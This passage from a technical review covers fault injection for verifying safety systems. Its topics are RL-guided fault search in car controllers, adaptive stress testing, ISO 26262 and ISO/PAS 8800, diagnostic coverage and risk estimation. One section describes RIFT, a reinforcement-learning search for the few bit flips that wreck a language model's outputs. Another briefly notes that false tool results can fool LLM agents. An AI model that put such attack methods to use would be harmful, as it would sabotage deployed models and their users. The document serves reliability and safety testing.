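Equal computing time makes this a much better comparison than the one from 2020. But the random method was handicapped because it drew a new fault value at every simulation step, which was every tenth of a second in the cruise controller. Errors that change so quickly tend to cancel out before the car reacts. In the 2020 study, random stuck values were critical in 3 of 100 drives, whereas only about one in 520,000 of these random sequences violated the cruise-control specification. The figures are not strictly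 comparable because the two models differ. Still, a baseline that held one random value for a whole drive would have been fairer. In the examples the researchers plotted, the learned fault signals reach high values, so holding the velocity signal at either end of its range might have worked too.

The results depended heavily on the set-up. DDPG, the algorithm from the 2020 study, found no faults in either system with its default settings. On the cruise controller, the engineer's mixed reward accounted for 11 of the 20 faults and the plain distance reward for only 3. On the emergency brake, the temporal-logic reward accounted for the most faults. Tuning took more than five times as long as training with default settings, judging by how many random simulations fitted into the same time. Tuning raised the number of emergency-brake faults found from 1 to 6 but didn't find any more cruise-control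 faults.

In the published peer review, a referee objected that testing only one location and one type of fault was hard to reconcile with the paper's broader claims. The researchers replied that their method could handle faults at several points, but that these were outside the study's scope.

### Small sets of bit flips in a language model

Combinations of faults are harder to search. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits, which form about 9 × 10^51 sets of five. In *RIFT*, Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque (2025) describe a method for finding the smallest set of bit flips that ruins such a model. They simulated an accelerator (a chip designed for AI) running GPT-2 Large, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model.

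RIFT first ranks all the weights by a mix of their size and their gradient, and keeps only a small fraction from the top of the list. An agent then starts each episode with no faults and adds or removes one at a time, always flipping the top bit of the chosen weight. The agent uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in state s. Here the state is the current set of faults. After each step, the method updates the estimate:

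*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))*

The new state is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far one result moves the estimate.

On average, 5.4 flips reduced the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions to 0.25%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the models must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. This failure is complete, but a simple check of the output format could probably catch it. Flips that produced plausible wrong answers would be harder to notice, and the RIFT agent's reward does not favor them.

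Khalil and colleagues compared RIFT with four other methods:

| Method | Critical scenarios found | CPU hours | Fault scenarios in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random injection | 65.3% | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| Ranking by weight size | 73.8% | 245 | 8,400 |
| Ranking by gradient | 79.2% | 198 | 6,100 |
| GenBFA, an evolutionary search | 84.6% | 388 | 4,700 |
| RIFT | 91.7% | 187 | 847 |

The RIFT paper emphasises that RIFT found 7.5 times as much per hour as random injection and 2.2 times as much as GenBFA. However, it found only 1.2 times as much as the gradient ranking. Much of RIFT's own performance also depends on its ranking. With the ranking, the agent found a set of about five flips in Llama 3.1 within 50 episodes, whereas without it the agent still had 47 flips after 50 episodes and needed 890 for a similar result. The paper doesn't test RIFT's ranking with a simple search that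 doesn't learn, so it's unclear how much the learning contributes.

The percentages in the table are best read as shares of a reference set much smaller than the full 10^51 combinations. Calculating that RIFT found 91.7% of critical scenarios requires a complete list of them, but nobody can check that many combinations, and the researchers don't explain where their list came from. Random injection's 65.3% is also surprisingly high. If critical scenarios are as rare as Khalil and colleagues argue, 120,000 random draws should find almost none of them.

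The published reward is a further problem:

*r = −(1 − accuracy) / (number of flips)*

An agent that maximises this reward will collect harmless flips. In Llama 3.1, whose normal accuracy is 69.9%, 100 harmless flips give a reward of −0.003, while five flips that destroy the model give about −0.2. Removing the minus sign doesn't help, because the undamaged model then gets 0.3 (the formula counts zero flips as one) and the destroyed model gets 0.2. The published rule for saving the best set also starts from minus infinity and accepts only lower values, so it would never save anything. The software presumably works differently from the published description.

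Khalil and colleagues then used the results to decide which parts of the memory to protect. Error-correcting codes for the vulnerable regions covered 88.5% of critical faults and increased chip area by 13.8%. They calculate that this gives 12.8 times as much coverage per unit of added area as keeping three copies of everything. The advantage is about 1.25 times over the more ordinary alternative of applying the same codes to the whole memory, which covered 95.1% of critical faults and increased area by 18.7%. The 88.5% is also exactly the share of RIFT's critical faults that lay in attention and normalisation layers, so it seems to measure protection against the faults that this search found. A different search might have found others elsewhere.

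### Rewarding likely failures

The agents in these experiments earn reward for damage, however improbable the fault. Adaptive stress testing also rewards likelihood. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure in a simulator, and applies it to a prototype system that prevents aircraft from colliding. The search controls disturbances in the environment, which need not be component faults. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

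*maximise P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being in E*

Here s_0 to s_t are the states of the simulation, a_0 to a_t are the disturbances, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The simulator can be a black box as long as it returns the probability of each step and whether a failure has occurred.

Adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities ranks paths in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so the reward for each step can be the logarithm of its probability. Suppose one path to a crash needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another needs three in a row with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The total reward is ln(0.0001) ≈ −9.2 for the first path and 3 × ln(0.1) ≈ −6.9 for the second. The agent therefore learns to choose the second path, which is ten times as likely (1 in 1,000) even though it needs more disturbances.

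With this reward alone, the agent would do best by causing no unusual disturbances. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes the usual remedy of subtracting a constant from the reward for any run that ends without a failure. An optional term, such as one based on the distance between two vehicles, shows the agent which safe runs came closest to failure.

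Several algorithms can carry out the search. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spends more runs on promising branches. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found, and it did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's path and changed the reward to combine severity with likelihood.

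Using likelihood to guide the search steers it away from failures that would almost never happen, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Engineers may have good data on sensor noise or how pedestrians walk, but they are much less likely to know how often a speed sensor sticks at 40 km/h after 12 seconds. If they get that probability wrong, the agent would look for the wrong failures.

### One failure found many times

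An agent that has found a successful fault is rewarded for repeating it. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil acknowledge that each agent looks for the most severe fault, not for as many faults as possible. To find others, they suggest retraining, changing the settings or adding a penalty for known faults. Adding a penalty requires deciding what counts as a different fault. If a sensor stuck at 81 km/h counts as different from one stuck at 80, the agent can keep finding near-identical versions of the same failure without being penalized.

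Moradi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the earlier cruise-control study. They did not want training to converge (settle on a single answer), because the agent would then stop exploring. The 19 critical faults they found could still be variations on one failure, since the count doesn't measure how different they are.

*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition separately from discovery. It describes a security-testing platform that disturbs real microcontrollers, not AI components. The study compared two search methods on three small programs, running ten campaigns of up to 5,000 attempts for each method on each program. One method, RL-Q, is based on a simplified form of Q-learning. The other, SOBAS, trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict the outcome of each attempt.

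| Goal | Better method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first successful fault | RL-Q | 1.9 to 4.6 times fewer attempts |
| Repeat a successful fault | SOBAS | 7.3 to 21 times as often |
| Find different successful settings | RL-Q | 318 after 400 successes, compared with 244 |

The results on the first goal overlapped enough that Hossain and colleagues don't claim a statistical difference. They measured variety on only one of the programs, where about 72% of RL-Q's successful faults were at new settings, compared with 15% for SOBAS. Counting only successful faults would have favoured SOBAS, even though most of its successes repeated earlier ones.

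Both methods also needed far fewer attempts than two versions of Bayesian optimisation, an established technique for resource-intensive experiments. But the Bayesian searches covered a much wider range of injection times, so this result doesn't show that the new methods search better. Only RL-Q and SOBAS were compared over the same range.

### Flaws in the simulator

The agent earns a reward for any violation in the simulator, even one that could not happen on the road. Suppose the simulated controller accepts a speed of 900 km/h that a real one would reject. Random injection would trigger this flaw only as often as it drew such values. An agent that found the flaw once would keep exploiting it because the reward is high, and the campaign could end with a long list of failures that no real car can have.

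Limits on the fault parameters remove some of these cases. Moradi and colleagues advise testers to take the limits from real faults, which also leaves the agent less to search. Limits don't help when the simulator's physics is wrong within the permitted range, for example when the tyres have too little grip. Neither cruise-control study reports a failure caused by such a flaw, but they didn't replay their faults on a real car, which would have revealed one. Engineers can also check a failure in a more detailed simulator, but each run there usually takes longer, so searching it from scratch is slow. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes how to shorten the search by finding failures in a simpler simulator first, then adapting them to the detailed one with the backward algorithm.

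### When the system changes

A trained agent would be more valuable if engineers could reuse it after a software update or on a similar product, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Moradi and colleagues write that one configuration can't serve different applications or even different driving scenarios. In the 2023 experiments, the most successful combination on the cruise controller was an algorithm called SAC with the engineer's mixed reward, which found five faults, but SAC found none on the emergency brake with any of the three rewards. Hossain and colleagues don't claim that what their methods learn on one program will transfer to another.

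These results concern different systems or scenarios. An agent might transfer more easily across a small update to one controller, but none of the studies trained an agent on one version and used it on the next. Even if the old agent still worked, it would search first where the old version was weak. The update may have fixed those weaknesses and created one somewhere else.

Lee describes a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two systems by searching for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Engineers can use it to check whether an update has made anything worse. They have to run a new search for every update, and the search does not target failures that both versions share.

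### Finding faults faster without covering more

Suppose a speed sensor is dangerous whenever it sticks below 40 km/h, and also when it sticks between 118 and 119 km/h during one particular second of the drive. An agent will probably find the first group quickly, because the cars get closer together as the stuck value approaches 40, which raises the reward. If the faults around the second group are harmless, the reward won't guide the agent toward it. As the agent learns, more of its runs go to the first group.

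Reinforcement learning may also be unable to reach some faults. Khalil and colleagues gave their agent at most 8,000 weights to choose from, which is one in a million for a model with 8 billion. The agent sometimes explores by choosing at random, but only among those 8,000.

Uniform random injection is slow, but after a campaign without failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on how common dangerous faults are. No such bound can be calculated from runs chosen by an agent, because each choice depends on earlier results. For the same reason, 19 critical faults in 100 guided runs can't be treated as a failure rate. According to both Moradi studies, an agent's failure to find a fault doesn't prove that none exists.

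Engineers can combine guided search with random sampling by reserving some runs for random faults, as Colucci and colleagues allow in their importance sampling. In a campaign of 3,000 runs, an agent could choose 2,700 faults and a uniform random draw the other 300. If none of the 300 causes a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for the whole fault model, including faults never tried. If all 3,000 runs were random and none caused a failure, the bound would be 0.1%, so giving 2,700 runs to the agent makes the bound ten times looser.

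## What does a fault injection campaign verify?

A failure found by guided search is enough to show that the system violates a requirement never to fail that way, though it doesn't show how common such failures are. How the engineers chose the fault hardly matters for verification. They need a stated requirement, a fault that the requirement covers and a record of how the system behaved.

Fault injection best supports the narrow claim that a particular safeguard meets its requirement under the faults and conditions tested. *Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicle Functions by Simulation-based Fault Injection* (Juez, Amparan and colleagues, 2017) reports that in research, in industry and in the car safety standard ISO 26262, injection has mostly been treated as a way to check safety mechanisms, and much less as a way to forecast how dependable a system will be.

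### A monitor with a deadline

The experiment by Juez and colleagues provides realistic numbers for an example. They simulated a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, keeping its lane at 45 km/h in a city. They injected faults on a curve, into a steering system without safeguards, and measured how long each fault could last before the car went out of control. The limit was a sideways drift of

*(lane width − vehicle width) / 2*

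In a 3-metre lane, for instance, a car 1.2 metres wide can drift 0.9 metres either way. The worst fault tested in the trajectory controller, which keeps the car on its planned path, was an output frozen outside its normal range. This fault could last 400 milliseconds before a hazardous event. Of that time, 240 milliseconds were allowed for detecting the fault and reacting, during which the car travels 3 metres, and the other 160 for bringing the car under control.

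Suppose engineers now add a monitor that switches to a simpler backup controller and alerts the driver when the output freezes. The requirement could be: "Whenever the controller's output freezes while the car is keeping its lane in a city at up to 45 km/h, the backup takes over within 240 milliseconds." In signal temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", this becomes

*G (output frozen → F[0, 240 ms] backup active)*

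A campaign to test it might look like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Injected faults | Output frozen at its last value, or at a value outside its normal range |
| Starting points | 25 positions along a curve |
| Conditions | 15, 30 and 45 km/h, on dry and wet roads |
| Runs | 2 × 25 × 3 × 2 = 300, plus 6 without a fault |
| Pass criterion with a fault | The log confirms the freeze, the backup takes over in time and the drift stays within the limit |
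| Pass criterion without a fault | The backup stays off |

The log has to show that the freeze happened, because otherwise a run in which the injector did nothing would pass. The campaign also includes fault-free runs, because a monitor that kept the backup on permanently could pass all the other runs.

The result also depends on which faults are injected. A simple range check catches a value outside the normal range, but a frozen output repeats its last value, which looks plausible. On a straight road the correct output hardly changes either, so the monitor may be unable to recognise the freeze within 240 milliseconds. The requirement as written counts the 240 milliseconds from the freeze, which may be stricter than the engineers intended, so they would have to decide whether to count from when the output becomes wrong instead.

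### What a pass and a failure show

Suppose the backup takes over in time in 299 runs but needs 310 milliseconds in the last one. The requirement covers every freeze, so this one run refutes it despite the 99.7% pass rate. The engineers should still replay the run, because the injector or the simulator could have caused the delay. Until they reproduce the delay on real hardware, they have refuted the requirement only for the simulated car. They also don't know yet what to fix, because the monitor may be slow, the backup may take too long to start, or the deadline may be stricter than the situation requires.

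If all 300 runs pass, the engineers can say that the safeguard met its deadline for two kinds of freeze, at 25 points on one curve, at three speeds and on two surfaces. They should also report the slowest run, since a worst time of 150 milliseconds leaves far more margin than one of 238. They can't say that the car is safe whenever its controller freezes, because they didn't test an output that freezes and recovers repeatedly, or a fault that also stops the monitor. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here, because the runs form a grid, not a random sample.

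According to *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, ISO 26262 and the more general safety standard IEC 61508 recommend fault injection "to prove that malfunctions" will not violate safety requirements. "Prove" is too strong unless the campaign covers every fault and condition in the requirement. Adding passing runs extends the campaign's coverage but doesn't make it complete.

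A single failure can be very useful. In *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection*, Piper, Winter and colleagues tested a commercial safeguard for AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture for cars. The safeguard monitors timing, for example by detecting tasks that exceed their time budget, so that a minor function can't delay a critical one. Their injections exposed a defect, which the supplier acknowledged and fixed. They argue that bit flips represent timing faults poorly and that simulators have trouble reproducing real-time behaviour. A campaign that only flipped bits in a simulator might therefore have missed the defect.

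### How ISO 26262 uses injection

ISO 26262 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It assigns safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For each level, it marks a method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither recommended nor discouraged (o).

Reyes (2012), in *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, summarises the place of fault injection in the first edition:

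| Part of the standard | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Part 4, system | Highly recommended at ASIL C and D, for safety measures that normal operation doesn't trigger |
| Part 5, hardware | Recommended at the highest levels, to analyse how a hardware safety mechanism responds to faults |
| Part 6, software | Highly recommended at ASIL C and D, with arbitrary faults that corrupt software or hardware components |

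According to Parasoft, a company that sells testing tools, the second edition recommends fault injection for software unit tests at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil report that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes fault injection mandatory.

ISO (2018) published the second edition of the hardware part in December 2018. It is still current, but a revision is under way. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the new Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as verification and the qualification of software components.

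Rana, Staron and colleagues (2013), in *Increasing Efficiency of ISO 26262 Verification and Validation*, found that ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at many stages of testing, from single software units to the whole vehicle. They wrote that carmakers at the time injected faults mainly into single electronic control units or software systems, late in development, and rarely into complete functions. Piper and colleagues add that the standard gives very little guidance on how to design the experiments. Two suppliers can therefore both report that they followed the recommendation even if one injected timing faults and the other only flipped bits.

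### Diagnostic coverage

For hardware, ISO 26262 also asks for numbers. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. It is close to fault-tolerance coverage, but each kind of failure counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

*diagnostic coverage = sum of (λ_i × c_i) / sum of λ_i*

Here λ_i is the rate of failures of kind i, and c_i is the share of them that the mechanism detects. Injection can supply c_i, but the rates have to come from other sources, such as field data or tests of the chip technology.

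Suppose a chip's memory fails 80 times in a billion hours and its control logic 20 times. In the injection runs, the safeguard detects 99% of the memory faults and 70% of the logic faults. Diagnostic coverage is then (80 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.70) / 100, or 93.2%. Engineers who injected equal numbers of both and counted detections would get 84.5%. Both calculations use the same detection rates, but only the first weights them by how often each part of the chip fails.

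The result also depends on how engineers treat harmless faults. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) presents a method that first identifies which faults would make the circuit fail without a safeguard, then injects only those. Every run then tests the safeguard, whereas many faults in an ordinary campaign have no effect for the safeguard to detect.

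Augusto da Silva (2022), in *EDA Tools and Methodologies for Reliable Nanoelectronic Systems*, used formal analysis to identify additional faults that cannot disturb safety-critical functions. Suppose a safeguard detects 900 of 1,000 faults, and the analysis shows that 60 of the other 100 are harmless. The share of faults that are either detected or harmless rises from 90% to 96%, although the chip has not changed. The increase is legitimate as long as the analysis is right. Augusto da Silva also generated programs that a processor runs to test itself for faults, and measured in simulation how many faults they detected. With both methods, the test design met the requirements for ASIL C without a duplicate processor.

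According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), diagnostic coverage often determines whether a design meets its ASIL. The paper proposes a reinforcement learning agent that chooses injections and earns reward for gains in coverage relative to their cost. If coverage here means the share of faults detected, the agent could raise the figure by choosing faults that are easy to detect.

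### AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors in AI elements, systematic errors, or "output insufficiencies", where the AI's output is not good enough for the task. ISO (2024) published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full standard.

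Injection fits hardware errors most directly, since engineers can flip bits in a network's weights and see whether the safeguards respond. An output insufficiency, such as a pedestrian missed on a dark street, can occur without any fault, so engineers need suitable test scenes to find it. They can still use injection to test the rest of the car, by deleting a pedestrian from the network's output and checking whether another sensor triggers the brakes.

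The contents page of ISO's final draft lists sections on fault models, the special difficulties of verifying AI, and methods for testing AI components. The specification's scope excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a team still has to choose its own layers, bits and failure criteria. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, but the 2024 edition is still the published one.

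### When the requirement is unclear

ISO 26262 assumes that people write software to a specification. A machine learning system learns its rules from data, so its specification also has to cover the data and the training process (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*).

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) go through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement. They consider fault injection applicable to neural networks, for example by randomly altering trained weights. Judging the result is harder, because engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" but not the same requirement for pedestrians. Weighting each testing method by how strongly the standard recommends it, Salay and Czarnecki calculate that only 52% of the methods remain applicable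 without a specification, compared with 97% when there is a specification but nobody can interpret the model.

Partial specifications let testers check a corrupted network without knowing the correct label. For example, moving a picture one pixel to the right should not change whether the network reports a pedestrian. However, a network so badly damaged that it always reports "no pedestrian" would pass this check. Salay and Czarnecki also want engineers to check why a test passed. In the steering example, the backup might take over in time only because the frozen output crashed another program.

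Many requirements for learned components set limits on failure rates. Salay and Czarnecki note that ISO 26262 treats every failure on a software test as serious because developers can eliminate errors on known inputs, but that trained models usually get some test cases wrong. A team might therefore require a detector to miss at most 1% of pedestrians under a given fault. One miss would not refute that requirement, and three misses in 100 independent runs would be only weak evidence against it, because a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would miss three or more about 8% of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a miss.

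Results also depend on chance when the system itself behaves randomly. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same false tool result may fool an agent in one run and not in the next. If a checking step catches it 90% of the time, a single test will probably pass, and five in a row will all pass 59% of the time. Engineers need 29 runs of that injection for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Always picking the highest-scoring token, as Sun, Coalson and colleagues did, makes runs repeatable, but a pass then applies only to that setting, which may differ from the finished product's.

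These difficulties are one reason to test the safeguard around a network instead of the network alone. Salay and Czarnecki recommend ordinary programming wherever engineers can fully specify a safety requirement. For example, a car could pair a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional obstacle detector. Engineers could then corrupt the learned detector and check that the conventional one still stops the car in time, which is a requirement they can state exactly.

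### Repeating the injections after an update

Developers routinely rerun old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken, which is called regression testing. Reyes points out that engineers can script injections and include them in these tests, so that they run automatically. This is especially useful for AI components, since retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Engineers have to compare the old and new versions test by test. If each version fails 6 of the 300 steering tests, the new one may have fixed six failures and introduced six others. If the system behaves randomly, engineers also need to repeat the tests to tell whether a new failure comes from the change or from chance.

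Some injections are easier to reuse after an update than others. A frozen sensor or a false search result is the same test for any version of the system, but a flipped bit in one particular weight is not, because retraining may change that weight's value and role. Faults triggered by events, like some in the robot tests by Tian and colleagues, also carry over better than faults triggered at set times. If developers keep fixing the problems revealed by the same set of faults, the system may become good at handling those faults in particular, which is a reason to add some new ones each time.

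In 2026, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed set in a similar way, but to compare two safeguards rather than successive releases. They repeated 106 failed runs of language-model agents with each safeguard. Because every run had failed before, the test could not show whether either safeguard broke something that used to work. A regression set also needs runs that passed, because safeguards can do harm, as Esposito and colleagues found with image classifiers.

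## Can fault injection estimate risk?

A campaign can show that a safeguard copes with a frozen controller output, but not whether the car is safe enough to sell. That also depends on how often outputs freeze in use and how badly people get hurt when the safeguard fails. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce such questions to three: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its likelihood p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set:

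*R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N*

They distinguish risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same list without the likelihoods, {(s_i, x_i)}. A fault injection campaign on its own produces something close to that list. It shows that a stuck speed sensor can make a car follow too closely, but not how often this will happen.

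Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence", and plot a curve of how likely damage is to reach each level. They object to the common practice of multiplying likelihood by consequence to get a single number, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing.

### From a failure share to a failure rate

To get from injection results to the likelihood of a failure, engineers have to add up all the ways in which it can happen:

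*failure rate = sum over faults f and contexts c of rate(f) × P(c given f) × P(failure given f and c)*

Here rate(f) is the number of times fault f occurs per hour, and P(c given f) is the chance that the system is in context c when the fault occurs. Injection measures the last factor, the chance of failure given both the fault and the context. It can't measure the other two, because the engineers choose the faults and contexts.

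Suppose a speed sensor sticks once in a million hours, a rate of 10^−6 an hour, and the car breaks a safety requirement in 2% of the runs with a stuck sensor. If the runs match the conditions in which sensors really stick, the failure rate is

*10^−6 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^−8 an hour*

or one failure in 50 million hours. With 10,000 random runs, the margin of error on the 2% is about 0.3 percentage points, which moves the answer by about 14% either way. An error in the fault rate can do far more damage. If the sensor really sticks once in 100,000 hours, the failure rate is 2 × 10^−7, ten times as high, and a million more injections would not reveal the mistake.

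The context matters in the same way. Suppose the stuck sensor is harmless on an empty road but causes a violation in 20% of runs behind another car. The overall violation rate is then 2% for a driver who spends a tenth of the time behind another car and 10% for one who spends half the time there, even though the injection results are the same for both.

Each context should also be weighted by its probability given the fault, because the two may be linked. For example, it may rain during a tenth of all driving, but half of all sensor failures may happen in the rain because water gets into a connector. Engineers who weight rainy runs at one tenth would then underestimate the share of failures that happen on wet roads, where braking takes longer.

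All this gives a rate of failures, not of injuries. To complete the triplets, engineers have to divide the failures by severity. The figures in this table are invented, but they add up to the 2 × 10^−8 above:

| Scenario after the sensor sticks | Likelihood per hour | Consequence | Likelihood of this or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car follows too closely but hits nothing | 1.7 × 10^−8 | No injury | 2 × 10^−8 |
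| Collision at low speed | 2.5 × 10^−9 | Minor injuries | 3 × 10^−9 |
| Collision at high speed | 5 × 10^−10 | Deaths | 5 × 10^−10 |

The last column contains the points of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. A simulator can supply the speed of a collision, but engineers need accident data to estimate injuries from it. Many injection experiments stop well before estimating injuries. Jha and colleagues counted near misses among their hazards, and some of the safety failures that Tian and colleagues counted would have hurt nobody.

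### Correcting for a guided search

The raw share of tests that fail in a guided search is not a reliable measure of risk. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes testing to find as many failures as possible from testing to assess reliability.

Suppose 0.1% of the faults that occur naturally fall in a dangerous region, where 80% of them cause a failure. Of the remaining faults, only 0.01% do. The true failure share is

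*0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%*

If half of a search's runs are in the dangerous region, about 40% of all its runs end in failure, more than 400 times the true failure rate.

Importance weighting can correct this. Engineers count each run according to how much more often, or less often, the search picked that fault than nature would have:

*estimated share = (1/n) × sum over runs i of y_i × p(f_i) / q(f_i)*

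Here n is the number of runs, and y_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. p(f_i) is the natural probability of the fault, and q(f_i) is the probability that the search chose it. In the example, a run in the dangerous region has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, and any other run has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or 1.998.

In a campaign of 1,000 runs, about 400 of the 500 in the dangerous region fail. Because their weights are small, they contribute only 0.08% to the estimate. The other 500 runs will probably all pass, which leaves the estimate at 0.08%, a little too low. In about one campaign in 20, one of them fails. That failure counts almost double and raises the estimate to 0.28%. The estimates average 0.09% over many campaigns, but a single campaign of this size is unlikely to produce that figure.

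The correction works only if q is known and is greater than zero for every fault that could cause a failure. A fault that is never injected produces no run to weight. DriveFI never injects the faults that its Bayesian network rejects, and the RIFT agent never flips bits outside its shortlist of weights, so weighting can't turn their results into a failure share for all faults. A tiny q is also a problem, because a single failure can then get a weight large enough to dominate the estimate. An agent that learns while it runs could still meet the conditions, as long as it draws each fault at random, gives every fault a reasonable chance and records the probability of each draw at the time.

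Researchers already use related corrections when they test networks without injecting faults. Dong and colleagues describe a method by Guerriero and colleagues that selects test cases using clues about which inputs a network will probably get wrong, but still gives an unbiased estimate of the network's accuracy.

Weighting also requires p, the natural probability of each fault. Engineers who don't know p can weight their results as if they had drawn faults uniformly from the fault space. This corrects for the search's bias but still assumes that all faults are equally likely.

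### Where injection already feeds risk estimates

Reliability engineers have nevertheless used injection results in quantitative estimates for decades, so Morozov and colleagues' remark that injection is usually used for verification describes common practice more than a limit of the method. Soft errors are the clearest example. These are temporary bit flips, often caused by radiation, that don't damage the hardware. To estimate the failure rate, engineers multiply the rate of flips by a vulnerability factor, which is the share of flips that cause a failure. Injection is one way to measure that share.

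The classifier has 25 million 32-bit weights, which fill 800 megabits of memory. Suppose the memory has no error correction and each megabit suffers 50 flips in a billion hours. The whole network then suffers 40,000 flips in a billion hours, or one every 25,000 hours. If 2% of the flips cause a failure, the network fails on average once in 1.25 million hours. The owner of one car would probably never see a failure, but a fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use would have one every 12.5 hours on average.

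A beam test can measure the product of the two factors directly. If a beam is 300 million times as intense as natural radiation and a GPU in it fails six times an hour, the natural failure rate is 6 / 300,000,000, or 2 × 10^−8 per hour. One hour in the beam represents about 34,000 years of use. This calculation is valid only if the beam's particles resemble natural ones and failures increase in proportion to intensity.

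Fault-tolerance coverage enters Markov models in a similar way. Suppose two identical controllers run side by side, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. When one fails, a safeguard has to notice and leave the other in charge, which it does with probability C. Repair takes 10 hours, during which the remaining controller fails with a probability of about 0.001. The pair as a whole then fails at a rate of roughly

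*2 × 10^−4 × ((1 − C) + C × 0.001) an hour*

| Coverage C | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 × 10^−5 |
| 99% | 2.2 × 10^−6 |
| 99.9% | 4.0 × 10^−7 |
| 100% | 2.0 × 10^−7 |

Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% removes more than 80% of the failures, whereas halving the controllers' failure rate would remove only about half. Coverage, C, is therefore the most important number in the model, and injection is the obvious way to measure it rather than guess. Arlat and colleagues devoted much of their 1993 paper to the link between measured coverage and the rate at which faults occur.

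*Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Parhizkar, 2022) reviews methods that simulate how an accident develops over time. Parhizkar considers these methods well established where engineers have a lot of data. One of them, a dynamic fault tree by Dugan and colleagues, can represent imperfect coverage.

Fault injection can even support claims that ordinary testing can't. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this in the air would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. But suppose records from many aircraft show that a particular fault occurs less than once in a million hours. Engineers then need to show only that fewer than one in 1,000 of these faults prevents a safe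 landing, which takes about 3,000 random injections without a failure. This argument depends entirely on the records, however, and the one-in-a-billion limit must cover all other faults as well.

These calculations suit faults with a physical cause that recurs at a stable, measurable rate. They also require injected faults to behave like real ones. The tests by Tonetto and colleagues suggest that software injection can overstate a network's vulnerability fivefold, which would make the risk estimate five times too high as well.

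### Faults without a usable rate

Even for hardware, the right failure rate can be hard to find. Engineers usually get rates from the manufacturer or from reliability handbooks. According to Morozov and colleagues, these rates are averages over many operating conditions and normally combine all of a component's failures. A handbook may give a sensor's overall failure rate, but not how often the sensor sticks at one value or sends its data late.

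Suppose the handbook rate is one failure per million hours. If 1% of the failures are stuck values, the rate for that fault is 10^−8 per hour, and if half are, it is 5 × 10^−7. The estimated risk from that fault varies by the same factor of fifty.

According to Morozov and colleagues, a more detailed risk model generally represents the system better but needs more input data, so simplification causes less error and bad data causes more. Fault injection is at the detailed end, because a campaign can distinguish hundreds of faults by type, place and time. Hardly any of these faults will have a published rate. To collect the missing data, Morozov and colleagues suggest using AI to detect and store anomalies in running systems, and finding ways to adapt failure data from one system to another.

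A radiation-induced flip happens at some moment, so it can have a rate per hour, but a design flaw is in the program from the start. If the program crashes whenever two sensors disagree by more than a certain amount, the rate that matters is how often they disagree by that much. Engineers can't estimate that rate unless they know about the flaw, and if they do, they will normally fix the program instead. Morozov and colleagues say that engineers in practice follow strict development guidelines for safety-critical software and then assume in the risk assessment that it has no faults, but doubt that this assumption holds for the complex software of modern production systems.

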